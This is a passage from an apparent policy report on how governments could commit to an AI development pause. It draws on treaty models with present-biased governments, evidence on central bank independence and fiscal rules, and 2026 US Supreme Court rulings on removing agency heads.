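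The model also leaves out racing. In the model, a country's best policy does not depend on what other countries do, but a pause in AI development costs a country less if its rivals pause too. Suppose a rival's participation reduces the cost in the pause example from 10 to 6. The pause is then worth 1.5 on the day, even to a government with a β of 0.5, and needs no penalty. If the rival leaves, the cost returns to 10 and the government wants to leave as well. In a 2025 version of their paper, Harstad and Kessler say their model explains why a coalition would not unravel if, for example, the United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change. That is less reassuring for AI, because one country's departure raises the cost of staying for the rest.

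### Shallow treaties and domestic substitutes

The limit of three applies to treaties that require more of each member as more countries join. Harstad and Kessler also consider conventions, which require the same fixed increase in effort from every member however many countries join. Nobody joins such a convention if β is 1, because a country's signature does not make the others do any more. If β is below 1, every country is willing to join if the required increase is at most 2(1 − β)/β. When β is 0.6, the increase can be as high as 133 per cent, even when the harm is fully shared. A modest AI convention could therefore attract many more states than an ambitious treaty.

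Harstad and Kessler describe these conventions as self-enforcing, because a government that withdraws can no longer bind its successors. But this depends on withdrawal taking effect after a delay. A government that can ignore the convention today avoids the burden of complying, so a convention without a notice period still needs some penalty for breaking it.

When countries differ in present bias, the most biased governments (those with the lowest β) gain the most from a given convention, so they are the ones that sign.

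If a government can bind its successors at home, it no longer needs a treaty for that purpose. Harstad and Kessler find that the limit then falls back to three and nobody joins a convention. In their model, a country with a strong domestic law or agency is therefore less eager to sign a treaty.

### Why strong bias weakens compliance

Harstad and Kessler then let members break the treaty. If one does, all the others give up their extra cuts from the next period on with probability q. Some present bias makes countries more willing to comply, because they value the treaty more. But a strongly biased government gives little weight to retaliation, because it comes later. The treaty also requires more of such a government, because its predecessors wanted larger cuts. Compliance is impossible unless the present-bias parameter β is greater than 1/δ − 1, where δ is the ordinary discount factor, which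 reduces the value of each further period.

Their illustration sets q at 0.5, δ at 0.9 and ε/γ at 0.1. With those values, their two conditions give the following limits:

| β | Largest group that would join | Largest group that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | None |

The smaller number in each row is the most members a treaty can have. That limit is ten when β is 0.6 but only seven when β is 0.2, although governments with the lower β are more biased and more eager to sign.

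With fully shared harm, three countries would join at either value of β. But if δ is 0.9, they would comply only if retaliation were at least 51 per cent likely when β is 0.6, or 69 per cent likely when β is 0.2. In the pause example, the government's loss from retaliation must exceed 5 if retaliation is certain to come a period later, or 10 if there is only an even chance of it. A secret breach makes retaliation even less likely, because other members cannot retaliate against a training run they do not know about.

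## Statistical evidence on central bank independence

Delegation is the easiest of the four devices to study statistically, because almost every country has a central bank and measures inflation. Economists have compared countries since the early 1990s, and inflation is usually lower in those whose laws protect the central bank from politicians. It is harder to establish whether the laws cause the lower inflation, which a government needs to know if it is considering putting an agency in charge of an AI pause.

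### How economists score independence

Most studies use a legal index to measure central bank independence. A researcher reads a country's central bank law, answers a fixed list of questions about it and scores each answer from 0 to 1. The newest studies use the index from Romelli (2022), which has 42 questions in six groups. A country's score is the average of its six group scores. The table shows five of the questions. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the questions within a group count equally.

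| Question | Scores 1 | Scores in between | Scores 0 | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the governor's term? | More than 8 years | 5 years (0.5) | Less than 4 years | 1.2% |
| On what grounds can the governor be dismissed? | No provision for dismissal | Only for non-policy reasons, such as breaking the law (0.83) | At the executive's discretion | 1.2% |
| Who has the final word in a conflict? | The central bank, on its legal objectives | The legislature, on policy (0.4) | The executive, unconditionally | 3.3% |
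| May the bank advance money to the government? | No | Yes, within strict limits (0.67) | Yes, without limits | 2.1% |
| Is price stability an objective? | Yes, the only or main one | Yes, alongside growth, with no priority (0.25) | No | 16.7% |

The weights are uneven because one group has 14 questions and another has only one. Letting the executive dismiss the governor at will, instead of only for non-policy reasons, would lower the index by 0.01, while putting growth on a par with price stability would lower it by 0.125. The dismissal clause probably matters more for commitment, since McCallum's objection to delegation was that a government can dismiss the cautious banker it appointed. In the 2010 speech *When central banks buy bonds*, Posen criticised early researchers for relying on long lists of legal attributes, as though independence were "a finely calibrated matter".

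A central bank's actual independence also depends on factors outside the statute. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, who published one of the first indices in 1992, pointed to informal arrangements with the government and even the quality of the bank's research department. They used the turnover of governors, the average number of changes per year, as a rough measure of actual independence. High turnover suggests that governments remove governors who displease them, but low turnover is harder to interpret because a governor who always obeys may stay for decades.

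### The first comparisons

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared central banks' legal independence with economic results across countries. Early comparisons of this kind found that countries with more independent central banks had lower and often less volatile inflation. But a comparison with one observation per country cannot separate the effect of the central bank law from the effects of other differences between countries.

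Cukierman and colleagues' index covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989, including many developing ones. Early studies found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in advanced economies but not in developing countries. High turnover of central bank governors, however, was associated with high inflation in both groups. One likely reason for the difference is that legal independence is a poorer measure of actual independence where governments often ignore the law.

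Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 such studies in a meta-regression, which treats each study's estimate as a data point and is used to explain why the estimates differ. They found publication bias, meaning that the published average exaggerates the effect because researchers and journals prefer results that show one. After allowing for this bias, they still found a real effect of independence on inflation. But a meta-regression cannot fix a weakness that the underlying studies share, which in this case is that countries choose their own central bank laws.

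Low inflation does not seem to have reduced growth. According to *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, a brief from the European economists' network SUERF, the prevailing view is that independence improves price stability without harming growth, public finances or financial stability.

### Ten years after a reform

Later studies follow each country before and after its law changes. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) counts 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 reversals that reduced it across 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. The average independence score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in 2018–2023. The paper's main regressions cover 134 of these countries.

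The regressions predict a country's inflation from its independence score a year earlier, its inflation in the previous four years, and a fixed term for each country and another for each year. The country term controls for anything permanent about a country, such as a long-standing public fear of inflation, and the year term controls for whatever affects all countries at once, such as an oil shock.

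Past inflation is there because inflation lingers. A reform that lowers it this year also lowers it next year, and the effects add up. If b is the immediate effect and ρ is the share of inflation that carries over, the long-run effect is

b + bρ + bρ² + … = b / (1 − ρ)

For advanced economies, b is −2.39 and ρ is 0.649, which gives a long-run effect of −6.8. For developing countries, b is −6.16 and ρ is 0.638, which gives −17.0. These effects are for a move from no independence to full independence, with inflation measured on a scale that compresses very high rates. Athanasopoulos and colleagues estimate that a move from 0.25 to 0.75 on the independence index lowers annual inflation in the long run by 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and about 10 in developing countries. A little over a third of the effect comes in the first year, and they estimate that the full effect takes about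 ten years.

Half a point on the index is a very large reform. In slides from September 2025, Athanasopoulos and colleagues treat an increase of 0.05 as representative and estimate that it lowers the price level by about 14 per cent after ten years, or roughly 1.5 per cent a year. Their estimates for the average change of each kind are:

| Change in the law | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing countries |
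|---|---|---|---|
| All reforms | −13.7% | −7.2% | −15.1% |
| Large reforms | −17.0% | −3.6% | −22.4% |
| Reversals | +6.3% | +2.6% | +7.2% |

In developing countries, large reforms have larger effects and reversals raise prices, as one would expect if independence lowers inflation. In advanced economies, however, large reforms have only half the effect of the average reform, which is hard to explain if independence itself causes the fall in inflation.

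Reversals of central bank independence should be the most informative cases for commitment, but there is little evidence on them. A *Financial Times* column quoted in Trinity College Dublin's *Davide Romelli's research cited in FT* puts the rise in rich countries at 28 per cent over a decade, against 2.6 per cent in the slides on the same research. Such cases are rare and the margins of error are large, according to the column. Athanasopoulos and colleagues say in a summary of their work that they cannot claim that reversals mirror reforms.

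Not every reversal means that a government has taken back control. According to the SUERF brief, some central banks' scores fell over the last decade because they took on goals such as financial stability and climate change, or did more banking supervision. On Romelli's index, a central bank that is the sole banking supervisor scores zero on the question about supervision.

The main estimate also depends heavily on years of extreme inflation. When Athanasopoulos and colleagues drop the years in which inflation exceeded 50 per cent, the long-run effect for all countries shrinks from −12.9 to −5.4. When they drop every country that ever had such a year, it shrinks to −4.7. Both estimates remain statistically significant, but a country that has never had very high inflation should expect a much smaller effect from a reform than the main estimate.

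Romelli found that reforms tend to follow high inflation, IMF loans and democratic change. Inflation often falls after a peak whoever runs the central bank, so some of the fall after a reform might have happened anyway. Controlling for past inflation reduces this problem. Athanasopoulos and colleagues also replace each country's independence score with one predicted from its earlier score, its neighbours' laws and any recent IMF programme, and they still find a large effect. This method works only if those three predictors affect inflation solely through the central bank law, which is doubtful for IMF programmes because they usually require budget changes too.

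They also find that inflation spikes fade faster after a reform. The share of a spike that carries over to the next year falls from 0.65 to 0.42, so after two years 18 per cent of it would remain instead of 42 per cent. But this regression has no year terms, and most reforms came after 1990, so a worldwide change in how inflation behaves could produce the same result. In *Changing central bank pressures and inflation*, Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and Yared argue that economic and political forces drove inflation down across the world over the past four decades. They think that global economic forces now push it up. If they are right, central banks will find it harder to keep inflation low in the coming years than when most of these data were collected.

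### When governments change the governor

Legal scores of central bank independence change only when the statute does, so they don't capture a government replacing the governor. The IMF working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) studies 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024.

The three economists classed a change of governor as routine if it followed clear rules and the news at the time mentioned neither displeasure with the old governor nor political favour towards the new one. All three read the news on the remaining cases independently. If they agreed that a personal scandal had caused a departure, they classed it as routine too. They classed the rest as politically motivated. These made up 50 of the 132 changes, or 38 per cent. The share was 13 per cent in advanced economies and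 48 per cent in emerging markets. In four countries at least three-quarters of the changes were political, while eleven of the 28 central banks had none.

A government that replaces a central bank governor for political reasons does not always want lower interest rates. One of the clear examples from Bolhuis and colleagues is Argentina in 2015, where Mauricio Macri replaced a governor he considered unqualified. They therefore also divide new governors into orthodox ones, who use conventional tools and keep monetary policy separate from government finance, and unorthodox ones, who are more willing to experiment or to coordinate with the government. Of the political appointees, 36 per cent were unorthodox, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

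The study compares countries where a political change has just been announced with countries with no change at the time, allowing for recent inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates. It excludes wars, fixed exchange rates and IMF programmes. Short-term interest rates fell after a political change, even after subtracting expected inflation. Interest rates hardly moved after routine changes. Following a political change, economic growth sped up, and inflation and expected inflation rose during the first year, although the inflation estimates are very uncertain.

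Expected inflation five years ahead rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years of the appointment of an unorthodox governor, but stayed about the same after the political appointment of an orthodox one. Expectations of long-term growth did not change in either case, so forecasters apparently saw no lasting benefit from the looser policy.

Forecasters also expected political appointees to react less to inflation. For each extra point of expected inflation, they expected interest rates to be 0.49 points higher under political appointees and 0.73 points higher under other governors. This fits the temptation that delegation is supposed to remove, which is to intervene because growth rises soon afterwards, even though the harm to the central bank's credibility lasts longer.

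Bolhuis and colleagues find almost no relationship between a country's legal protection of its central bank, as scored by Romelli's index, and either its share of political changes or how far long-term inflation expectations exceed the official target. The share of political changes predicts this gap better. Expectations exceed the target by about one percentage point in countries where political changes are the majority and by more than two where they are the norm. With only 28 central banks, the study could miss a modest effect of the law. It could also miss a strong one if the countries most prone to interference adopted the strictest laws.

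### Appointments after a reform

A government that has given up control of interest rates has more reason to care who sets them. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) test this with 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They use biographies, press coverage and a survey answered by 262 economists to rate each appointee's independence.

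Ioannidou and colleagues find no sign that legal reforms had their intended effect of making appointees more independent, even when the reforms specifically concerned appointment, term of office and dismissal. Where the central bank could set monetary policy itself, reforms meant to protect governors were associated with more political appointments. This is close to the relocation that McCallum predicted, with the temptation moving from the interest rate to the choice of governor.

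The tendency was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or had an IMF programme, where an outside body could withhold something the government wanted. This suggests that an agency may be safer when a lender or treaty partners also have an interest in its independence.

When a governor's independence rating was one standard deviation higher, inflation during their time in office was on average 0.46 percentage points lower and the probability of a sovereign debt crisis was 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues caution that the causation may run the other way, since governments under financial strain may be more likely to appoint allies. Investors, however, seem to expect political appointees to do worse. Government bonds returned 0.12 per cent more in the 11 days around the announcement of an appointment when the appointee's rating was one standard deviation higher.

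Turkey is an extreme case. Its central bank is independent in law, but President Erdoğan has long quarrelled with it over interest rates. Ioannidou and colleagues record that Murat Uysal became governor in July 2019 and lasted 16 months. His successor, Naci Ağbal, lasted less than five. The economist DeLong quotes a *Financial Times* column that names Turkey among the countries whose leaders pushed interest rates down despite rising inflation and "paid an evident price". Such cases can also be hard to classify. In 2024 another Turkish governor resigned amid reports that her father had interfered in the bank's work. Bolhuis and colleagues class her departure as non-political, partly because her deputy succeeded her.

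Removing a governor is only the most visible form of pressure. A list of dismissals misses governors who give way and keep their jobs, so it understates how often governments get what they want. Binder (2021) looked for other forms of pressure in country reports written for investors and found that reported political pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. A law may also be less clear than its score suggests. The US Federal Reserve Act allows the president to remove a board member "for cause", and the meaning of that phrase was at issue in *Trump v. Cook*.

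### Who wants low inflation

Posen's view that a central bank needs a powerful group to defend it could also explain the early correlations, because such a group could produce both independence and low inflation. Posen found that between 1950 and 1989, countries whose financial sectors opposed inflation more strongly tended to have more independent central banks and lower inflation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all countries have a strong financial lobby and 3 per cent inflation, while the other half have a weak one and 9 per cent inflation. The central bank's legal status makes no difference to either figure. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second have independent central banks, average inflation is 4.2 per cent in countries with an independent bank and 7.8 per cent in the rest. A simple comparison would then make independence appear to lower inflation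 by 3.6 points.

In a companion study, *Central bank independence and disinflationary credibility*, Posen (1995) also doubts that time inconsistency explains why inflation differs between countries. That would weaken the evidence for Rogoff's model even if independent central banks do have lower inflation.

Following countries over time answers part of Posen's objection. In the invented example, adopting an independent central bank would not change a country's inflation, and the country terms in Athanasopoulos and colleagues' regressions would control for the permanent difference between the two groups. But those terms cannot control for changes in the lobby. If the financial sector grows and then demands both lower inflation and a new central bank law, the estimated effect of the law will still include the effect of the lobby.

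Posen also predicted that independence may not reduce inflation over the long term in countries without the right political support. About 94 per cent of the reforms that Athanasopoulos and colleagues count came in 1990 or later, after the period Posen studied. If developing countries were the ones lacking that support, the large and lasting effect there is evidence against his prediction. The studies of governors fit his prediction better, since they show laws failing to protect the people who run central banks. None of these studies measures the strength of the financial lobby after 1989, so the prediction remains largely untested.

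Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008) argue in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that reform should do little where politicians already face strong constraints, because bad policies are less common there to begin with. It should also do little where constraints are weak, because the same people remain in power with the same motives. Consistent with this, they report that central bank reforms reduced inflation in countries with intermediate constraints and had little or no effect elsewhere.

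The larger effects in developing countries fit one half of this argument, that strongly constrained governments gain little from reform, because politicians in rich democracies tend to face more constraints already. They do not show whether reform fails where constraints are weakest, since the developing group includes both countries with very weak constraints and countries with stronger ones. In a European Central Bank working paper on the same 155 countries, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque find that reforms have the strongest impact in democracies, and that they improve monetary discipline more in countries that have not reversed earlier reforms. The result for democracies is in tension with the idea that strongly constrained governments gain little, although a democracy may place only moderate constraints on its leaders.

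Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect", in which government spending tended to rise where reform reduced inflation. This suggests that politicians who lost one way of rewarding supporters used another. An AI agency that limited the size of training runs could face the same problem, because a government that still wanted fast progress could subsidise data centres or move the work to a military programme outside the agency's authority.

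### What carries over to other agencies

Together, the studies make it likely that delegation has reduced inflation, at least in countries where inflation was high. They provide weaker evidence on whether delegation holds when a government wants its power back, because an average over fifty years includes many years in which the government was content with its central bank. The changes of governor test this more directly, but they mostly record conflicts that the government won. The 50 political changes exclude cases in which a government wanted to remove its governor but gave up because the law made it too difficult, so the 38 per cent is not a failure rate for delegation. Selection could also bias the results in either direction, and studies of AI agencies would face the same difficulty with far fewer countries to compare.

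The findings on governors suggest looking first at how a proposed AI agency would fill vacancies, because long terms and protection from dismissal help little if the government can appoint an ally to the next open post. Central bank reforms also seem to take about ten years to have their full effect, partly because the public has to learn that the bank will act on its promises. An agency created to impose a pause next year would face its first serious conflict before it had built a reputation for keeping its promises.

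A lasting constituency may be the hardest part of central bank independence to reproduce for an AI slowdown. Inflation harms creditors directly, and according to the column that DeLong quotes, the public's dislike of inflation gives independent central banks much of their legitimacy. People can see prices rise and complain. If a government abandons an AI pause, the harm may come years later, or not at all, and few people would know in advance that it would affect them. Groups that gain immediately from a slowdown, such as workers in exposed jobs or companies behind the leading developers, could still defend the agency for their own reasons, as financiers defended central banks in Posen's account. But the companies might change sides once they had caught up and the limits applied to them.

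## Statistical evidence on fiscal rules

A legislature that limits future deficits is trying to resist the temptation to spend now and repay later. *Do fiscal rules matter?* (Brändle and Elsener 2023), a survey published by the Swiss finance administration, reports that by 2021 more than 100 countries had at least one fiscal rule, meaning a numerical limit on deficits, debt or spending. Governments also publish their deficits every year, so anyone can check whether they kept to the limit. Deficit limits have therefore become the best-studied case of legislatures binding their own later decisions.

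Selection is again the main difficulty, since governments that worry about debt are more likely to adopt a rule. Brändle and Elsener point out that governments may also adopt a rule when they expect to meet it easily, such as when the economy is recovering from a crisis. The deficit would then fall after they adopted the rule even if the rule had no effect.

### The average of thirty studies

Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined 30 studies from the previous decade in a meta-regression, the method that Klomp and de Haan used for central banks. Taken at face value, the studies show that fiscal rules restrain governments. But studies that don't account for the possibility that governments choose rules to suit themselves tend to overstate the effect. In a 2016 version of the paper, Heinemann and colleagues also report publication bias,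 since journal articles are more likely than working papers to present a statistically significant restraining effect. Once they allow for both problems, the effect is no longer significant at the usual levels.

This result is weaker than the one for central banks, where an effect remained after correcting for publication bias. Fiscal rules may still have an effect, but it could be small, or vary so much between countries that the average is hard to estimate. Brändle and Elsener view the literature as a whole more favourably. They find fairly broad evidence that countries with rules have better budget balances and lower debt, although they acknowledge that economists still disagree about whether the rules are the cause.

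### Italian towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants

One way to avoid the selection problem is to study governments that did not choose their own rule. In *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016) study Italian municipalities. In 1999 the Italian state began to limit the growth of every municipality's "fiscal gap", its deficit excluding debt service and state transfers. A municipality that broke the limit faced a 5 per cent cut in those transfers, a ban on hiring and a 30 per cent cut in certain staff bonuses. In 2001 the state exempted municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants.

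Comparing towns just below 5,000 residents with towns just above it after 2001 would not isolate the effect of fiscal rules, because mayors' pay also jumps at that threshold, from 2,169 to 2,789 euros a month, and better pay attracts more educated candidates. Comparing small and large towns before and after 2001 does not work either, because their budgets were already following different trends.

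Grembi and colleagues combine the two comparisons in three steps:

1. They estimate the difference in deficits between towns just below and just above 5,000 inhabitants in 1999 and 2000, when the rule applied to both. The mayor's pay could explain this difference, but the exemption could not.
2. They estimate the same difference for 2001 to 2004, when both the pay and the exemption could affect it.
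3. They subtract the earlier difference from the later one, which leaves the effect of the exemption.

As a hypothetical example, if towns just below the threshold had deficits 5 euros per person higher than towns just above it before 2001, and 25 euros higher afterwards, the exemption added 20 euros per person.

The study covers 1,050 municipalities with between 3,500 and 7,000 inhabitants. Grembi and colleagues put the effect at about 20 euros per person, or 2 per cent of a town's budget. The estimate depends on how far from the threshold they look. Towns close to the threshold are more alike, but a wider range includes more towns and so gives a more precise estimate.

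| Effect of the exemption, in euros a head | Narrow window | Wide window | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | +17.5 | +9.5 | 13.4 |
| Fiscal gap | +59.5 | +48.5 | 190.8 |
| Tax revenue | −76.1 | −34.7 | 184.8 |

The exempt towns seem to have used their exemption to lower taxes. Their property tax rate was about 14 per cent lower and their income tax surcharge about 30 per cent lower. Grembi and colleagues found no clear change in spending, but those estimates are very imprecise.

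The method would fail if towns had manipulated their population to escape the rule. They had little chance to do so, since the state decided on the exemption only in December 2000 and the national statistical office runs the census. A mayor whose town fell below 5,000 would also have taken a pay cut. Grembi and colleagues found no sign of manipulation in the census figures. They also found that towns on either side of the threshold had not reacted differently when the rule was introduced in 1999.

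This makes the study more convincing than a comparison between countries, because a country with a strict rule usually wanted one. In the study, a population cutoff in national law exempted a town of 4,900 people but not one of 5,100, regardless of how thrifty either town was.

The exemption raised deficits only in towns where the mayor could stand for re-election. This is what we would expect if the rule had restrained politicians who wanted to please voters before an election, so the study comes close to testing whether the rule worked as a commitment device. The rule seems to have restrained these politicians even though many towns broke it. The state never published a list of offenders, but Grembi and colleagues estimate that 68 per cent of municipalities complied. Those that did later received about 10 euros more per head in transfers, which suggests that the state enforced the penalties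 at least some of the time.

The study measures what happened when the state relaxed a rule, and imposing one may not have an equal and opposite effect. The rule was also a national law, which mayors could not repeal in the way a parliament can repeal its own laws. The Italian state itself exempted small towns two years after introducing the limit, and from 2005 it changed the rules frequently, at one point moving the exemption threshold to 3,000 inhabitants and back. For an AI slowdown, the closest parallel to the Italian towns would be a state that answers to an international body that can withhold something from it, such as access to advanced chips.

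### Rules in constitutions

A legislature can make its own rule harder to repeal by putting it in the constitution. *Balanced budget rules and fiscal outcomes* (Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann, 2018) uses data going back to the nineteenth century to compare changes in debt in countries that adopted a constitutional balanced-budget rule with changes elsewhere. It estimates that such a rule lowers public debt by about 11 percentage points of GDP on average, mostly through lower spending, and makes a debt crisis less likely.

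With the same method and sample, Asatryan and colleagues find no evidence that balanced-budget rules in ordinary legislation affect debt. One would expect this if governments can easily change ordinary laws. However, support for lower debt may have grown in the countries that amended their constitutions, which could explain both the amendments and the savings.

Asatryan and colleagues also studied nine countries in Africa, Europe and Latin America individually, comparing each with a weighted mix of countries without a new rule. The results broadly agree with the main estimate, but a rule's success depended heavily on the country's circumstances.

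### The European Union's deficit and debt limits

The European Union's fiscal rules have treaty status, but its members vote on whether to penalise one another. Each government is supposed to keep its deficit within 3 per cent of GDP and its debt within 60 per cent, or to reduce any debt above that limit at a satisfactory pace. Later reforms added limits on spending growth and on the structural deficit, which excludes the effects of the business cycle.

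The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with these four limits and disregards legal exceptions. On this measure, members complied in just over half of all cases between 1998 and 2021, including years before some of the limits existed. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied a third of the time or less. Average compliance was 33 per cent in countries with very high debt and 67 per cent in those with low debt. This gap is partly a result of non-compliance, since repeated breaches add to debt, but it also means that the limits were met least often where debt was highest.

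Large members tested the penalties early. In November 2003 the European Commission proposed to step up the deficit procedure against Germany and France. The Council, in which national ministers vote, refused. Two years later the members changed the rules to take more account of the business cycle.

There was a reasonable argument for the reform. The original deficit limit made no allowance for recessions, so it could force a government to cut spending during one, when cuts do the most harm. But a government that borrows more in bad years needs to borrow less in good ones, and most members did not. In 2007, at the end of a boom, more than 80 per cent of them met the deficit and debt limits, but far fewer met the structural limit, and only a few kept spending growth to a rate the economy could sustain. The governments had asked for flexibility in the downturn and then failed to save in the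 upturn, which looks more like present bias than a change of mind for good reasons.

The EU suspended its limits during the pandemic and reformed them again in 2024. Before the reform, under the tracker's debt test, a country with debt above 60 per cent of GDP had to reduce the excess by a twentieth a year, averaged over three years. From 2025, a country with debt above 90 per cent has to reduce it by one percentage point a year. For Greece, whose debt was 146.1 per cent of GDP in 2025, this cuts the required fall from about 4.3 points a year to 1. Measured compliance may therefore improve even if governments behave as before. This is similar to a prediction of Arawatari and Ono's model, in which voters who expect to break a strict ceiling choose a lax one.

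Even so, many governments remain above the limits. Eleven EU members had deficits above 3 per cent of GDP in 2025, and twelve had debts above 60 per cent, according to Eurostat figures in Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). In *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026), the European Fiscal Board calls for rigorous enforcement of the new rules. When EU IFIs, a network of national fiscal watchdogs, surveyed its members, just over a quarter thought their country was likely to respect its 2026 spending target in full.

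### The Swiss and German debt brakes

Switzerland's debt brake, in force since 2003, ties federal spending to revenue adjusted for the business cycle, which allows deficits in a recession and requires surpluses in a boom. Voters approved it by a large majority. Brändle and Elsener describe it as the blueprint for the debt brake Germany adopted in 2009, which limits the structural deficits of the federal government and the states to 0.35 per cent of GDP each, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse*.

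Both rules are written into their countries' constitutions, which differ in how hard they are to amend. A Swiss amendment needs the approval of a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, while a German one needs two-thirds of each chamber of parliament and no popular vote.

Germany's rule also has an escape clause, which allows a majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, to suspend the limit in an emergency. They did so for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The government then tried to move 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, and in November 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled this unlawful. The Bundestag responded by declaring an emergency for 2023 as well, when the year was almost over. A year later, a dispute over whether to suspend the limit again helped to bring down the governing coalition. So the debt brake did restrain a government that wanted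 to borrow, and getting around it was politically damaging. But the people who wanted the exception also decided whether there was an emergency, and only the court constrained them.

The larger override came in March 2025, when the incoming coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats agreed with the Greens to exempt most defence spending from the limit. They also set up a fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality that can borrow 500 billion euros. Debt-financed military spending is now around 100 billion euros a year, according to taz's *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*.

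The three parties passed the amendment in the outgoing Bundestag. *„Atmende Schuldenbremse“*, an article in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit, points out that they would not have had the 420 votes they needed in the new one. The supermajority requirement did not stop them, but it forced them to hurry and to bargain with a party outside the coalition.

Whether they were right to do it is a separate question. The case for more defence spending had changed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and nobody writing the rule in 2009 could have anticipated that. The infrastructure problem was more predictable. Taz blames the debt brake for years of underinvestment in assets such as the rail network, the side effect Bergmann and Moretti's model predicts when a cap restrains a present-biased government. Brändle and Elsener find that well-designed rules do not generally reduce public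 investment, although very rigid ones can.

In July 2026 a government commission on reforming the debt brake finished its work without agreeing on a plan. Most of its 15 members still considered a structural deficit limit a suitable tool and wanted defence spending back under it eventually. They disagreed about how soon and on what terms:

- The members close to the CDU/CSU wanted to keep the 0.35 per cent limits while debt exceeds 60 per cent of GDP, and to bring defence back between 2029 and 2035. This would remove more than 100 billion euros a year of borrowing from a federal budget with tax revenue of a little over 400 billion.
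- Those close to the Social Democrats proposed a transition until 2040 and additional borrowing for investment, which would raise the overall limit to 1.5 per cent of GDP.
- The economists Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber preferred to rely more on EU rules and to add full employment as a criterion.

Any of these plans would need another two-thirds majority. The requirement that once protected the debt limit now protects the exemptions from it.

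Switzerland has avoided an override on this scale, but in 2022 its parliament gave itself until 2035 to pay off the debt from the pandemic, far longer than the law had previously allowed. The contrast with Germany may also be due more to voters than to the rule. Swiss voters approved the debt limit by a large majority, so Swiss politicians may have faced less pressure to break it than German politicians did.

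### Which rules governments keep

The record of constitutional rules suggests that high legal rank helps, but governments often ignore the EU's limits, which also have high legal rank. A more likely explanation for the German and European results is that rank matters when a court or another independent body is willing to enforce the rules. In a study of EU compliance, López-Villavicencio (2024) concludes that better fiscal discipline does not require strong rules.

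Many countries have a fiscal council, a public body that checks the government's forecasts and reports on whether it is keeping to its rules. Brändle and Elsener find that well-designed councils are associated with more accurate forecasts and better compliance. In the EU, countries that set up their councils before 2011 have compliance scores about 20 percentage points higher than those that did so later, though the early adopters may have been more careful with money to begin with. A fiscal council is a much smaller step than delegation, because the government still makes the decisions and only gives up judging its own performance. An AI council could similarly report whether the condition for a pause had been met, which would make it harder for a government to avoid the pause by denying the facts.

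Rules also need some flexibility, and Brändle and Elsener list provisions for the economic cycle as one feature of a good rule. But governments tend to use all the flexibility they get. From 2011 the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP from the structural and spending limits, and countries that missed the limits came to miss them by about 0.5 per cent on average. Similarly, if a law allowed developers to exceed a computing cap by a tenth, the effective cap might end up a tenth higher.

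Governments have kept to the EU's simple deficit and debt limits more often than to its structural and spending limits. It is easy to check whether a deficit exceeds 3 per cent of GDP, but the structural deficit depends on an estimate of how much the economy could produce, which economists often revise years later. However, the simple limits also made public finances look healthy in 2007, just before the financial crisis. An AI law would involve the same trade-off. Regulators with access to a data centre can measure the computing power used in a training run, so a limit on it would be fairly easy to enforce, but developers could obey it and still build more dangerous systems by improving their algorithms.

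## Case histories of independent agencies outside monetary policy

An agency can hold a government to a pause only if the government cannot easily replace the people who run it. For most of a century, the US Congress tried to ensure this by letting the president dismiss the heads of certain agencies only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom President Roosevelt had fired over his politics, but it overruled that decision on 29 June 2026.

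### Two rulings on the same day

The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) arose from President Trump's firing of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. By law, commissioners served seven-year terms and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

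The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that officials who use this power do so on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The 1935 ruling had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answered that the FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court, all of which he considered executive.

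In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result, voting five to four to leave Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to fire Cook, whose 14-year term runs to 2038, in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board, which she denies. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Court held that courts can review such a dismissal, that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to reply, and that the Fed's protection against removal is constitutional.

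The Court did not fully define the "cause" that a president needs to fire a governor. It called for a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Roberts wrote that with a lower threshold, any misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

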